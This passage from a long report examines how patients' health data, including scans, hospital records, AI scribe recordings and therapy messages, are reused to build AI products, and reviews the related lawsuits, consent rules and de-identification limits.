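Scans pose a separate privacy problem because bodies are distinctive. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification* (2022), Packhäuser and colleagues trained a neural network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it was right about 96% of the time. Someone who already had one named X-ray could use such a tool to look for the same patient's other images in a collection with names removed, even if any writing on the images had been blacked out.

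Defenders of de-identification reply that few real attacks are known, and that most of those succeeded against data that had not been properly de-identified. The best evidence for this is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011), by El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, which found 14 attacks, nearly all by researchers, and only two of them on data that met a recognised standard. In a test on American health records that met HIPAA's standard, the attackers correctly identified 2 of 15,000 patients. Weld was also an unusually easy target, because newspapers had reported his hospital admission.

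This reply is a good answer to the claim that anyone can identify the patient behind any record, but it is less convincing as proof that the records are safe. A thief or data broker who identified patients would have no reason to publish the result, and the patients would have no way of finding out. The review is also 15 years old, and since then far more personal data has become available to match against, and matching software has become much better.

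Removing names is therefore not enough. I-MED and Epic also made the data less precise and bound the recipients by contract, and Epic keeps its patient-level records in a system that it audits. These controls also affect whether the data legally count as de-identified. A spokesperson for the Australian regulator told the consumer group CHOICE, in *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, that data that count as de-identified under strict controls "may not be de-identified in other contexts", such as public release. If the I-MED files leaked, the same scans could become personal information again, so patients depend on a contract and a security system that they cannot inspect.

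### Why patients have struggled to sue

In the United States a patient cannot sue under HIPAA, which leaves enforcement to the government. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient of the University of Chicago Medical Center, sued the university and Google on other grounds. In December 2016 the university had agreed to give Google the electronic records of its adult patients, so that Google could develop software to predict medical events. The trial court's ruling, *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago*, quotes the privacy notice in which the hospital promised patients it would get written permission before any "sale of your medical information".

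Dinerstein sued for himself and the other patients. He argued that the notice and a form he signed on admission formed a contract, which the university had broken. He also claimed that Google had intruded on his privacy and that both organisations had unjustly enriched themselves, according to Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). The university had removed identifying details, and its agreement with Google banned any attempt to identify patients. Dinerstein worried that Google could identify them anyway because it knows a great deal about people from its other services.

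The trial court dismissed the case in 2020. On 11 July 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, lack of standing, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. Standing to sue in federal court requires a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. The judges treated re-identification as a hypothetical future harm, according to Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023). They also found the contract argument implausible because Dinerstein had signed a release that let the hospital use his medical information for research.

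The court did not decide that the sharing was lawful, and state courts can apply their own rules on who may sue. But the federal rule is hard on these patients, because a patient whose record nobody has yet re-identified has no injury to show, and the better the company hides what it does with the data, the less a patient can prove. The patients in the Dinerstein case could not show that anything had happened to them, while those in the English Prismall case failed because some of them might have had nothing private in their records.

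The signed release also shows how much a general form can permit. A patient who agrees on admission to let a hospital use his information for research is unlikely to expect Google's engineers to train a model on it.

### Who profits, and what patients are owed

I-MED was on course for A$1.35 billion in revenue in the 2024 financial year, according to press reports that CHOICE cites. That figure covers its whole business, so it does not show what the scans earned as training data. Still, the AI venture gained a product that regulators in more than 40 countries have reportedly approved. Harrison.ai has since become the venture's sole owner.

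The payments in Cosmos are less direct. Hospitals pay no licence fee for the database and nobody may sell the data. But a company that wants to fund a study, such as a drug company, may have to pay Epic, which passes part of the money on to some or all of the contributing hospitals. The contract gives patients none of it. Epic also gains a prediction tool that its competitors would find hard to copy, and offers it only to hospitals that contribute. A hospital therefore has a commercial reason to contribute its patients' records, and then a further reason to stay with Epic.

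The case for a personal share is weak in practice. Waxler and colleagues found that their model improved steadily as they added data, which suggests that the value lies in the size of the pool. Any one record out of 118 million makes almost no difference, so a fair price for it would be tiny. American courts have also been unsympathetic to such claims. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that a man did not own the cells his doctor had taken and turned into a profitable cell line, but that the doctor should have told him about the commercial interest before operating.

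The case for telling patients is much stronger. Even if no one is ever re-identified, a person can reasonably object to helping a company build a product. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group with no connection to the software company, goes further and wants organisations to get people's explicit consent before de-identifying their data to develop AI. Enrico Coiera, a professor of health informatics at Macquarie University, told CHOICE that patients should be asked. He would agree to non-commercial research on his own data if the data were secure and de-identified.

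Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, has argued instead that consent has become an empty exercise because nobody has time to read the documents. It proposes exempting some businesses that commit to acting in people's interests. The complaint about documents is fair, since the average Australian would need 46 hours to read all the privacy policies they come across in a month, but it doesn't justify telling patients nothing. I-MED could have put a sentence about AI training on its appointment forms, with a box for patients to tick if they objected. It had tens of millions of studies to draw on, so it could probably have done without theirs.

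## AI scribes: recording the conversation between patient and doctor

An AI scribe is an app that records a medical visit and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise type. It creates a new record, whereas I-MED's scans and the records in Cosmos existed before anyone wanted to use them for software. Suppliers often call this "ambient" documentation because the app runs in the background while doctor and patient talk.

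The law firm Alston & Bird cites a study in which AI scribes saved doctors a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment and cut after-hours work on records by 29.3%. Hack (2026) reports in *What AI scribes mean for Cleveland patients* that Cleveland hospitals say scribes give doctors more time with patients. But since late 2025, patients in the United States have filed at least four lawsuits over visits that they say hospitals recorded without permission. In all four cases, the scribe came from Abridge, a Pittsburgh company.

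### What happens to one conversation

A man seeing his doctor about back pain might mention that he has been drinking more since his brother died, and his wife, who has come with him, might add that he has stopped sleeping. A doctor typing the note might write one line about alcohol and leave out the rest, but with an AI scribe, the supplier receives everything the couple said.

| Stage | What happens | What the patient can still do |
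|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | The hospital can send a notice or a consent form | Refuse without having to face the doctor |
| Start of the visit | The doctor starts the app on a phone or tablet | Say no, so that the app records nothing |
| During the visit | The audio goes to the supplier's servers, where software turns it into text and drafts a note | Ask the doctor to stop, though the supplier already has the first part |
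| After the visit | The doctor corrects the draft and files it in the record | Read the note and ask for corrections |
| The following weeks | The supplier holds the audio and transcript, then deletes or reuses them | Often nothing, unless the hospital offers a way to request deletion |

Gerke and Simon (2025) report in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* that, in early versions of these tools, people at the supplier reviewed the recording, the transcript and the note before the doctor saw them. Newer versions send the draft straight to the doctor, so the doctor's check is the only one. That check matters because the software sometimes adds things that nobody said, and it can make more mistakes with accents that were rare in its training data.

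Hospitals seldom tell patients how long the supplier keeps the audio. The only figure from the lawsuits is "about a month", which a San Diego clinic reportedly gave to a patient who asked. Deleting the audio quickly protects privacy, but afterwards nobody can compare the note with what the patient said, and a doctor who spots an odd sentence weeks later must rely on memory.

The supplier can start reusing the audio as soon as it receives it. The recording and the corrected note can both help the supplier improve its product, since the doctor's corrections show where the software went wrong. Like any contractor under HIPAA, the supplier may de-identify this material for its own use only if its agreement with the hospital allows it. Audio is harder to de-identify than text, because HIPAA's list of identifiers includes voice prints. Gerke and Simon suggest that a supplier would need either to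 alter the patient's voice or to destroy the audio and keep only a de-identified transcript.

By this stage the patient has gone home. Anything he should know about reuse has to reach him before the doctor starts the app.

### The four lawsuits

Jose Saucedo went to a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego in July 2025. He later found a statement in his medical notes that he had been told about the recording and had consented to it. He says that neither happened. De Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that Saucedo alleges the clinic apologised when he contacted it and told him the recording could stay on the supplier's servers for about a month.

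Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, the clinic's owner, in a California state court in late November 2025, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients after it began using Abridge in April 2025. They want damages, corrected records and a court order to stop Sharp using the tool without proper consent.

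Accounts differ on how the false statement got into the notes. De Marco reports an allegation that Abridge inserted it automatically, while Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* reports an allegation that the clinic marked patients as having consented without asking them. Sharp declined to comment. The case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

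On 8 April 2026 three patients sued two other Californian hospital groups, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court. In Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), their lawyers allege that the hospitals gave doctors no standard script for asking permission and gave patients no reliable light or sound to show that the app was recording. They also allege "upon information and belief", meaning they have reason to suspect it but have not yet proved it, that the supplier, Abridge, could use the recordings for "model improvement". Abridge is not a defendant. The patients describe their own visits briefly and without dates, so their case looks less concrete than that of Saucedo, who can point to a sentence in his own record.

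O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reported on 5 November 2026 that a new lawsuit over Abridge and Allegheny Health Network, a 14-hospital group in Pennsylvania, alleged breaches of the state's wiretapping law. The network belongs to Highmark Health, which also sells health insurance. Abridge and Highmark announced in 2025 that they would use the scribe across the network and work on prior authorisation, an insurer's advance approval of a treatment, while the patient and doctor are still talking. There is no public evidence that Highmark's insurance staff receive recordings. But under the plan, the conversation would also be used to decide what the insurer will pay for, which a patient who agreed to note-taking might not expect.

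In the fourth case, WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reported on 27 November that a mother, using the name Jane Doe, had sued the Ohio hospital in federal court over its recording of her two children's visits. Their care there had included mental health services. "No one told them, before or during the visit," her lawyers wrote, that the tool was capturing every word.

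She also alleges that Abridge used recordings to improve its products and that the hospital did not properly get parents' consent for this, sometimes leaving out the details about AI training. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that she objects to a family's most private disclosures becoming "raw materials" for AI. The hospital replied that it "strongly" disputes the allegations and that its technology is secure and complies with HIPAA. Its reply did not settle whether Abridge trained on the recordings.

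All four lawsuits are class actions in which the plaintiffs want to represent other patients as well as themselves. In the United States, a judge must certify the class before they can do so, which normally happens months or years after filing. Van Alstin writes that the Dayton case "has been awarded class-action status", but the case was only days old at the time, and WHIO reported only the filing. The Sharp and Sutter cases began as proposed class actions, and no account of them describes a judge certifying a class.

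### Why the patients rely on wiretapping law

HIPAA gives these patients little recourse. Drafting notes counts as treatment or operations, so HIPAA does not require a hospital with a proper supplier agreement to get patients' permission to use a scribe. Patients also cannot sue under HIPAA.

Lawmakers wrote wiretapping laws to prevent secret recording, and the laws apply from the moment recording starts. Alston & Bird points out that the patients in the Sutter case do not need to show that anyone later misused the audio. A hospital can follow HIPAA and still record someone unlawfully, so compliance does not answer the Dayton mother's complaint that nobody told her about the recording.

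In California, section 632 of the Penal Code forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances suggest that someone in it wants it to stay among those present. Conversations in a medical examination room are a clear example. If a patient's wife joins in, her consent is needed too, and Alston & Bird advise hospitals to tell relatives and carers about the recording as well as the patient.

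The section does not require a signature. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a case about telephone calls, California's Supreme Court explained that a business may record its calls if it tells callers at the outset, because a caller who has heard the warning cannot reasonably expect the call to go unrecorded. By that reasoning, a clear warning at the start of a visit may be enough. But a patient who has waited six weeks for an appointment can't walk out as easily as a caller can hang up.

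The potential damages explain much of the lawyers' interest. A person recorded unlawfully in California can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, or three times the actual loss if that is more. If Sharp unlawfully recorded 100,000 patients once each, the total would be $500 million. These rules give Californian patients with a recording claim a much easier starting point than Andrew Prismall or Matt Dinerstein had.

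The patients' second California claim, under the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, looks weaker. The Act generally bars a hospital from disclosing medical information without a written authorisation much like HIPAA's, and the patients say they never signed one. But the Act makes an exception for companies that process medical data or do other administrative work for a hospital, and Sutter and MemorialCare can plausibly argue that a scribe's supplier is one. The Act also lets patients claim $1,000 each if a hospital negligently releases their records. In 2014, in a case against Sutter over a stolen computer, a California appeals court held that patients must show that someone actually viewed the information. Here, the patients would have to show that a person at the supplier listened to the audio or read the transcript.

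Federal wiretapping law is less strict than California's because it requires only one party's consent, and the doctor who starts the app is a party to the conversation. The main exception is a recording made to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Gerke and Simon describe *US v Hollern*, in which a chiropractor had patients sign forms allowing recording for medical purposes, then used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment. A court convicted him under the federal law. Using recordings to train a scribe is very different, but the case shows that a patient's agreement to one use of a recording doesn't automatically cover another.

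Where the patient lives therefore matters a great deal. Pennsylvania and Washington, like California, generally require everyone's consent. Ohio follows the federal rule, so the Dayton mother may do better by challenging what happened to the recordings afterwards than by showing that nobody asked her. Patients can also lose in states with strict laws. *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed a claim under Pennsylvania's wiretapping act against a health care provider whose website had allegedly passed on what patients typed into its search bar. It is easier to bring a claim over a scribe that records a whole consultation, but the patients suing in Pittsburgh will still have to plead exactly what the app captured.

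### The patient who asked for her recording

Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports that an automated scribe was running in March 2026 during Gail Renee Raphael's last visit with her primary care doctor, and that she later went to court to obtain the recording.

In August 2026 a trial judge in Washington State ruled against her. The American Medical Association called it one of the first rulings of its kind in the country. Washington law gives patients a general right to see and copy their health information, but a provider can refuse if the information was compiled and used solely for certain purposes, including administrative ones. The judge treated the audio as administrative, much like the rough notes a doctor makes before writing up the visit.

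Comparing the recording to a doctor's sticky notes is partly fair. Few people think a patient has a right to every sticky note, and the finished note guides her treatment, which she can read. A right to the audio would also push hospitals to keep recordings longer, so a break-in at the supplier's servers would expose more of them.

But a recording contains the patient's own words, not just what the doctor chose to write down. It is also the best evidence in a dispute about the note. Someone in Saucedo's position, whose record listed him as having consented, could settle the question by playing the first minute of the visit. The exception for information used *solely* for administration also becomes harder to apply if the supplier keeps the audio to improve its product, so a hospital that wants to rely on this ruling has a reason to forbid that reuse in its contract. The ruling is from a trial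 court and does not bind judges elsewhere.

### What Kaiser's therapists say

Kaiser Permanente, one of the largest health care organisations in the United States, announced its rollout of Abridge, an AI scribe, in 2024. Its mental health clinicians must get a patient's consent before using it. CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reported that, according to several of these clinicians, the consent process does not cover how long the supplier keeps recordings, where it stores them or who can access them. They say they cannot tell patients because Kaiser has not given clinicians this information.

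Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker at Kaiser in Oakland who doesn't use the tool, has asked managers about it in meetings. She summarised their answer as "We are compliant. That's it." Ligia Pacheco, who treats patients remotely in Southern California, said a colleague who raised concerns was told it was unprofessional to bring personal beliefs about AI to work.

They also describe pressure to use Abridge. Marcucci-Morris, who represents fellow union members in disputes over late paperwork, said managers in those disputes frequently recommend it as a way to save time and avoid discipline. If she is right, some of the clinicians who ask patients for consent have had little choice about using the tool themselves.

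Marcucci-Morris sits on the union's bargaining committee, so her account comes from one side of a labour dispute. The central complaint is easy to check, though, and Kaiser could fix it by printing the storage period and the list of people with access on one sheet of paper.

AI scribes pose an added privacy risk in therapy sessions, because a scribe's draft filed in the main record does not get the extra protection that HIPAA gives to a therapist's separate notes. Under a 2025 Illinois law, a licensed therapist who wants to record or transcribe a session with AI must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and must get consent. Agreeing to general terms of use does not count as consent.

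### Does a doctor have to ask?

In the American Medical Association's ethics journal, Gerke and Simon argue that the law of informed consent probably doesn't require doctors to mention a scribe at all. They work through the rules that might apply:

- Informed consent law makes doctors disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable patient deciding on a treatment. A scribe is not a treatment.
- With a few exceptions, doctors do not have to disclose AI that helps them to choose a treatment, so they are even less likely to have to disclose AI that only takes notes.
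- Software that merely transcribes is probably not a medical device under federal law.
- Federal transparency rules for certain medical algorithms bind the developers of record software, and typically not doctors.
- A California law known as AB 3030, which requires providers to disclose AI-written messages about a patient's health, covers only messages sent to patients, and exempts any that a clinician has read and reviewed.

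The argument seems right, but it covers only the duty to explain *treatment*. Gerke and Simon acknowledge that wiretapping law imposes a separate duty to get consent to *recording*. They also think that a doctor's ethical duty to explain the tool is probably wider than the legal one, and they worry that doctors with no legal duty to disclose the risks have less reason to learn about them. The step about medical devices holds for a tool that turns speech into a note, but it becomes weaker as suppliers add features that interpret what the patient says.

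Their article starts with an invented patient, XY, who refuses recording on a form before a first appointment. XY wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms, and does not want the question recorded. At the clinic, an assistant remarks that "most patients consent", and the doctor explains that the clinic's notes now depend on the tool. XY gives in and never asks about the drugs. The clinic had promised on the form that refusing would not affect care, but agreeing did affect it, because XY kept back a question about the symptoms.

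The best reason to ask at every visit is that a patient who signs a form in January doesn't know what he will need to talk about in June. He may agree to a recording when he has a sore throat but not when he needs to discuss drugs, abuse or an affair. The question takes ten seconds, so it is less open than a long form to the usual objection that people stop paying attention to repeated requests, as they did with cookie banners on websites. A harder problem is that a patient may not feel free to refuse a doctor who obviously wants a yes, and asking more often doesn't fix that. It helps to let patients refuse in advance and to make sure the doctor accepts the refusal without discussion.

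Some lawmakers have moved towards requiring disclosure. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use an AI system in connection with their care, a rule that appears broad enough to cover scribes. The rule doesn't require providers to ask permission, so a patient who doesn't want a scribe has to object on her own initiative.

In England the starting point is implied consent, the principle the Royal Free relied on. Patients can expect a doctor to write notes, and software that drafts them for the doctor is part of the patient's own care. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on scribes, the hospital or practice must assess the risks to data protection and patient safety before it starts, and should tell patients that it uses the tool. It would be difficult to argue that direct care also includes training the supplier's model on identifiable recordings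 to build its next product, because the regulator held that testing an app on the Royal Free's patients went beyond their direct care.

### How hospitals can ask

A sign on the wall is the cheapest way to tell patients about the recording. It may help a hospital defend itself in a Californian court if the judge accepts that the patient saw the sign and stayed. But patients on a video call don't see it, and others can't read the language or are too unwell to look. A sign also doesn't explain how to refuse.

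A consent statement built into the note template is worse than a sign because it appears whether or not anyone spoke to the patient. If Saucedo's allegation is true, his record contains a false statement, and the hospital can no longer rely on the same statement in the notes of patients who were asked.

The most careful approach combines a written consent form, renewed perhaps once a year, with a spoken question at each visit. The form can cover details a doctor has no time to explain at every visit, such as the supplier's name, how long it keeps the audio and whether it may reuse it. The spoken question gives patients a chance to change their minds. Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings*, a law firm's advice to businesses, recommends notice before the appointment, consent at the start and a visible or audible signal while the app records. *Health Care Providers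 Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026), from the law firm Feldesman, adds that staff should offer a way to opt out and write down refusals as well as agreements. Gerke and Simon propose showing patients a short video on the benefits and risks, then having staff answer their questions.

According to EMARKETER, Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for asking permission, so hospitals that use the tool do not have to write their own. Hospitals more often lack the information about storage and reuse that Kaiser's therapists were asking for, and patients' willingness to agree depends heavily on how much of that information patients get.

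The form should also ask separately, with its own checkbox, whether the recording may be used to train the AI. A parent may gladly let a scribe take notes so that the doctor can look at the child instead of a screen, and still refuse to have the recording used for training. If the form only offers yes or no to everything, she has to give up the scribe to keep the recording out of training, and most parents in a busy clinic will simply sign.

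## Therapy conversations used to build products

Some mental health providers now use AI scribes to record visits, the news site The Markup reported. Therapy by text message needs no scribe because the patient and therapist write the record themselves. The company that runs the service stores every message, partly so that patients can resume a conversation days later. This gives the company a large collection of messages from people in distress and therapists' replies, which is valuable to anyone building a chatbot.

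### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers have answered text messages from people in crisis, free and at any hour, since 2013. In 2016 it invited academics to apply to study its conversations, with identifying details removed, and its website ruled out commercial use with the words "Never ever ever." The promise had gone from the site by 29 July 2017, according to Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*. Reierson used to volunteer for the charity, so the data include his own messages.

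Loris.ai, a for-profit company with the same chief executive as the charity, launched in November 2017. Two months later the charity licensed Loris to use the conversations, again without identifying details. Loris made software to help customer service staff judge how frustrated customers were and calm them down.

The technology researcher danah boyd, who sat on the charity's board and voted for the plan, explained the reasons for it in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). The charity needed income and had turned down offers to buy its data outright. Its founder proposed a new business, partly owned by the charity, that would sell companies the kind of training volunteers received. The board refused to give Loris full access to the charity's systems and offered it the same controlled access as researchers. boyd was persuaded by the hope that if more people learned these skills,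 fewer would need a crisis line.

Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Three days later Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked the charity to end it, and the charity did so that evening.

### Can a person in crisis agree to terms of service?

The charity sent texters a link to its terms before each conversation. Reierson says the terms in 2017 gave the charity broad control and ownership of the data for any purpose. By the time of the Politico article, people had to agree to let the charity share their data with Loris before they could reach a counsellor, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*.

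Someone thinking about suicide is unlikely to open a legal document and is in no state to weigh a clause about data licensing. Refusing the terms also meant going without help. Reierson wrote in his petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to Reform Its Data Ethics* (2021), that vulnerable people "have little ability to give informed consent" at such a moment. Some of the texters were children, for whom research rules are stricter.

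On this point boyd agreed with the critics, writing that "A ToS [terms of service] is not consent" and that she had always assumed nobody would read it. But she thought the charity was right to use texters' messages without explicit consent to train its volunteers and to decide whom to answer first when too many people wrote at once. She thought it would have been unethical not to, because the next person in crisis would get worse help.

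That argument is persuasive for those two uses. Most texters would probably accept them as part of running the service, much as hospital patients expect doctors to learn from earlier cases. The argument is hard to extend to software for dealing with annoyed customers, and boyd wrote that she would not have voted for Loris had she known then what she knew by 2022.

The charity said in its defence that it had shared only anonymised data. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, its current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), adds that the relationship with Loris was public, that the charity never made money from identifiable information and that it ultimately gained nothing financially. The privacy campaign group EPIC (2022) objected to anyone extracting commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments, however carefully the text was anonymised.

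Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, is more sympathetic to data sharing. He edits the journal that published a paper about the charity's academic programme, and he points out that researchers may usually reuse de-identified data without consent if an ethics board assesses the risk. He thinks the charity's main mistake was to rule out commercial sharing and then allow it. But the ethics committee that vetted the academics' requests apparently had no say over the Loris deal, so that deal lacked the safeguard he recommends.

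### What the charity changed

In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022), Crisis Text Line said that it had asked Loris to delete the data, which Loris had not accessed since early 2020. It also put a short, plain-language summary at the top of its terms. The charity did not tell Vice whether Loris would keep selling products it had already built with the data (*Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*, 2022). Deleting the data would not change a model that Loris had already trained on it.

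The summary is an improvement, but the charity's permission to share data is still very broad. Under Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026), starting a conversation counts as agreement, and the charity may share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason". Texters can have a conversation deleted by sending the word DELETE, but the charity cannot take back anonymised data it has already shared. The policy does not rule out another deal like the one with Loris.

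### Companies that train on therapy messages

Talkspace, an American company that provides therapy by text, audio and video, has told investors that it trains AI on its patients' conversations. Its chief executive said that it had collected 140 million messages and that the data had helped to train a companion chatbot, according to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. The company launched the chatbot, called Tee, in June at $19.99 a month (Talkspace, 2026).

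Talkspace's *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025) allows the company to de-identify patients' information and use it "for any purpose, without your further authorization or consent". The notice gives developing AI tools as an example. Talkspace can change the notice at any time, and the new terms then apply to all the information it already holds, including messages patients wrote under the old terms.

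Patients who object to Talkspace using their therapy conversations to build products have little choice but to leave. Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists building new products among the uses of chat transcripts, audio and video, and tells anyone uncomfortable with the company's practices, "please do not use the Services". Patients can ask the company to delete their data or restrict some uses, but it doesn't have to agree to the restrictions. Many get Talkspace through an insurer, an employer or a school, so leaving may mean paying for therapy elsewhere.

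New York City, which pays for its teenagers to use Talkspace, got better terms. A city spokesman told Proof News that the company may use their data only to provide the service. So Talkspace can run its service without reusing the data, at least for a customer big enough to insist on it.

In 2022 three senators asked Talkspace whether it let companies such as Google and Facebook use patient data. Its chief legal officer replied that treatment data was "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026) says that Tee does not provide treatment, so it is hard to call training Tee a therapeutic purpose. The company could answer that the 2022 promise covered only identifiable records.

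The same policy bars outside AI suppliers from training on Tee users' conversations, and the company asks users for explicit permission before sending those suppliers personal information. However, its notice to therapy patients lets it train its own models on their de-identified messages without asking.

A STAT News report suggests that Lyra Health, which provides therapy as an employee benefit, used de-identified therapy transcripts to develop its chatbot. Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026) cite the report in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* and note that people who rely on such a benefit must accept the terms or go without the care.

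Companies may use records of in-person therapy to build products when therapists use their note-taking software. Some suppliers' terms let them sell therapy records and use them to train other AI, according to Jacobin's *Your Therapist’s Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025). However, one supplier told WNYC's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* that it deletes the audio immediately and never trains on what patients say.

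Stored transcripts also carry risks unrelated to AI. Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, sued her former employer for pregnancy discrimination, and Proof News found that the employer's lawyers had used a court order to get her Talkspace messages to her therapist. A therapist's ordinary notes would have contained only a few sentences about each session. Talkspace needs to store messages to offer therapy by text, but a company that also wants to train AI on them has a reason to keep them longer.

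### Why conversations are harder to de-identify than coded records

A coded health record is like a row in a spreadsheet. Emptying one column removes the name, and most of what remains comes from fixed lists of codes that thousands of other patients share. In a conversation, identifying details can appear in any sentence and in any wording, so software has to recognise them before it can remove them.

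Suppose a 41-year-old woman with post-traumatic stress disorder has weekly therapy sessions. Those facts, in coded form, fit thousands of people. Then she writes to her therapist: "I can't go back to the school. Everyone here knows I was driving the minibus, and Marek's mum works at the chemist's." Software deletes "Marek", so the message contains no name, date, address or number, but anyone who remembers a school minibus crash can look up the driver in the local paper. The message also reveals where Marek's mother works, although she has never used the service.

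HIPAA's list of identifiers ends with "any other unique characteristic", so the company should probably remove the mention of the minibus as well. A program that looks for names and numbers would miss it. If the company cuts more, it is left with "I can't go back. Everyone here knows", which is safer but gives a chatbot much less information about what is troubling her.

Even a small error rate matters with this much text. If one message in a hundred contained an identifying detail and the software caught 99% of those messages, it would still miss 14,000 in a collection of 140 million. A Crisis Text Line board member wrote that re-identification might be possible even after the charity had scrubbed the text, which is why its contracts forbade researchers to attempt it.

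### The case for a separate opt-in

Larrauri and colleagues argue that a company should need explicit consent to train AI on therapy data, separate from the patient's consent to treatment. They compare this with recording a session to teach other therapists, which requires the patient's specific consent on its own form. The patient can withdraw that consent at any time. Such recordings usually amount to less than one session a year, whereas an online platform can keep every session after a single click on "I agree".

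Their main argument is that a model built from some people's messages can be used to infer sensitive facts about others. Eysenbach quotes a 2015 talk in which Nancy Lublin, then head of Crisis Text Line, described patterns that software had found in its messages. She said that a text containing the words "numbs" and "sleeve" was a 99% match for self-harm, and that another combination of three words meant the person was questioning whether they were gay. The charity used these patterns to prompt its counsellors. But an employer or insurer could use a similar model to look for people likely to develop an expensive condition. Removing names from the original messages would not protect those people, because they need not have written any of them.

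Larrauri and colleagues add that nobody can foresee all the later uses of the data. They compare transcripts to the cells that researchers took from Henrietta Lacks, a cancer patient, without her consent in 1951, which were later used in ways nobody had imagined. They want regulators, insurers and health systems to require a consent form that explains in plain language what data the company will use and derive, what it will build and what commercial deals are involved. They also want patients on the boards that govern these systems and audit the algorithms, perhaps through groups such as the National Alliance on Mental Illness.

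A separate consent form can't describe later uses that nobody can describe when the patient signs. An opt-in works best when it covers one named product, so that the company has to ask again before it uses the messages for another. Patients on a governing board could deal with what the form misses, such as an insurer's request to license the finished model, but only if they had the power to refuse it.

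### Would an opt-in leave too little data, or the wrong data?

Companies and health systems often say that asking patients to consent to later uses is not feasible and would hold back innovation. Larrauri and colleagues reply that therapy transcripts differ from routine medical data because they are more sensitive and come from patients in distress. That is a good reason to ask for consent, but it does not show that asking is feasible.

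Asking for consent is practical for an online platform. Talkspace can ask anyone who logs in, while a hospital would have to trace people it treated ten years ago. A crisis line shouldn't ask at the start of a conversation, but it could ask later. Crisis Text Line already sends texters an optional survey afterwards, and its policy says that it may ask permission before publishing an anonymised version of their comments. It could add a question about using the conversation itself.

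Dataset size is not much of an obstacle either. If a tenth of Talkspace's patients agreed and wrote as much as the rest, the company would still have 14 million messages. Some people will even sell such data. WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes an anonymous website that paid $50 for 45 minutes of audio from a therapy session, presumably to train a chatbot. In a sense, the sellers opted in, but they could not know who was buying, and the recordings also included the therapist's voice.

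Skew is a more serious problem, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse, a possibility that studies of consent to the use of health records have examined. In mental health, those who refuse might include people with paranoia or people hiding from a violent partner. A model trained on few of them might miss signs that they were in danger. The company should therefore compare the two groups and test the model on people like those who refused before relying on it. But Talkspace's present terms also skew the data, because anyone who objects is told not to use the service. Those people miss out on the therapy too, which they could still have under an opt-in.

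Under American law, companies may generally use properly de-identified text without consent. But conversations are difficult to de-identify properly, and doing so does not prevent harm from inferences. Companies also do not have to submit such projects to an ethics board, as universities usually do. A separate opt-in seems the right rule for building a product out of therapy conversations. Using them to supervise or train the people who give the therapy is closer to patients' purpose in writing them, and clear notice may be enough.

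## Foresight: a model trained on the records of 57 million people in England

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a person's medical history, such as a diagnosis, an operation or a stay in hospital. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the health records of about 57 million people, roughly the whole population of England, without asking for their consent. The records stayed on a computer system controlled by NHS England, the body that runs the health service. In June 2025 NHS England paused the project after family doctors' organisations learned that the training data included GP records collected for Covid-19 research.

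### How it works and what it was for

Foresight works much like Epic's Curiosity, which estimates a patient's risks by generating many possible futures. The developers turn each patient's history into a sequence of codes. The sequence starts with facts that don't change, such as sex, then lists medical events in date order, with markers for the date and the patient's age. Here is an invented example: male, 2019, aged 61, high blood pressure, 2020, aged 62, Covid-19, hospital admission.

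*Foresight* (2022) describes a much smaller first version, which used doctors' notes from King's College Hospital and a south London mental health trust, along with a public dataset from an American intensive care unit. King's College London's *AI to predict healthcare needs* presents that trial as the basis for the national project.

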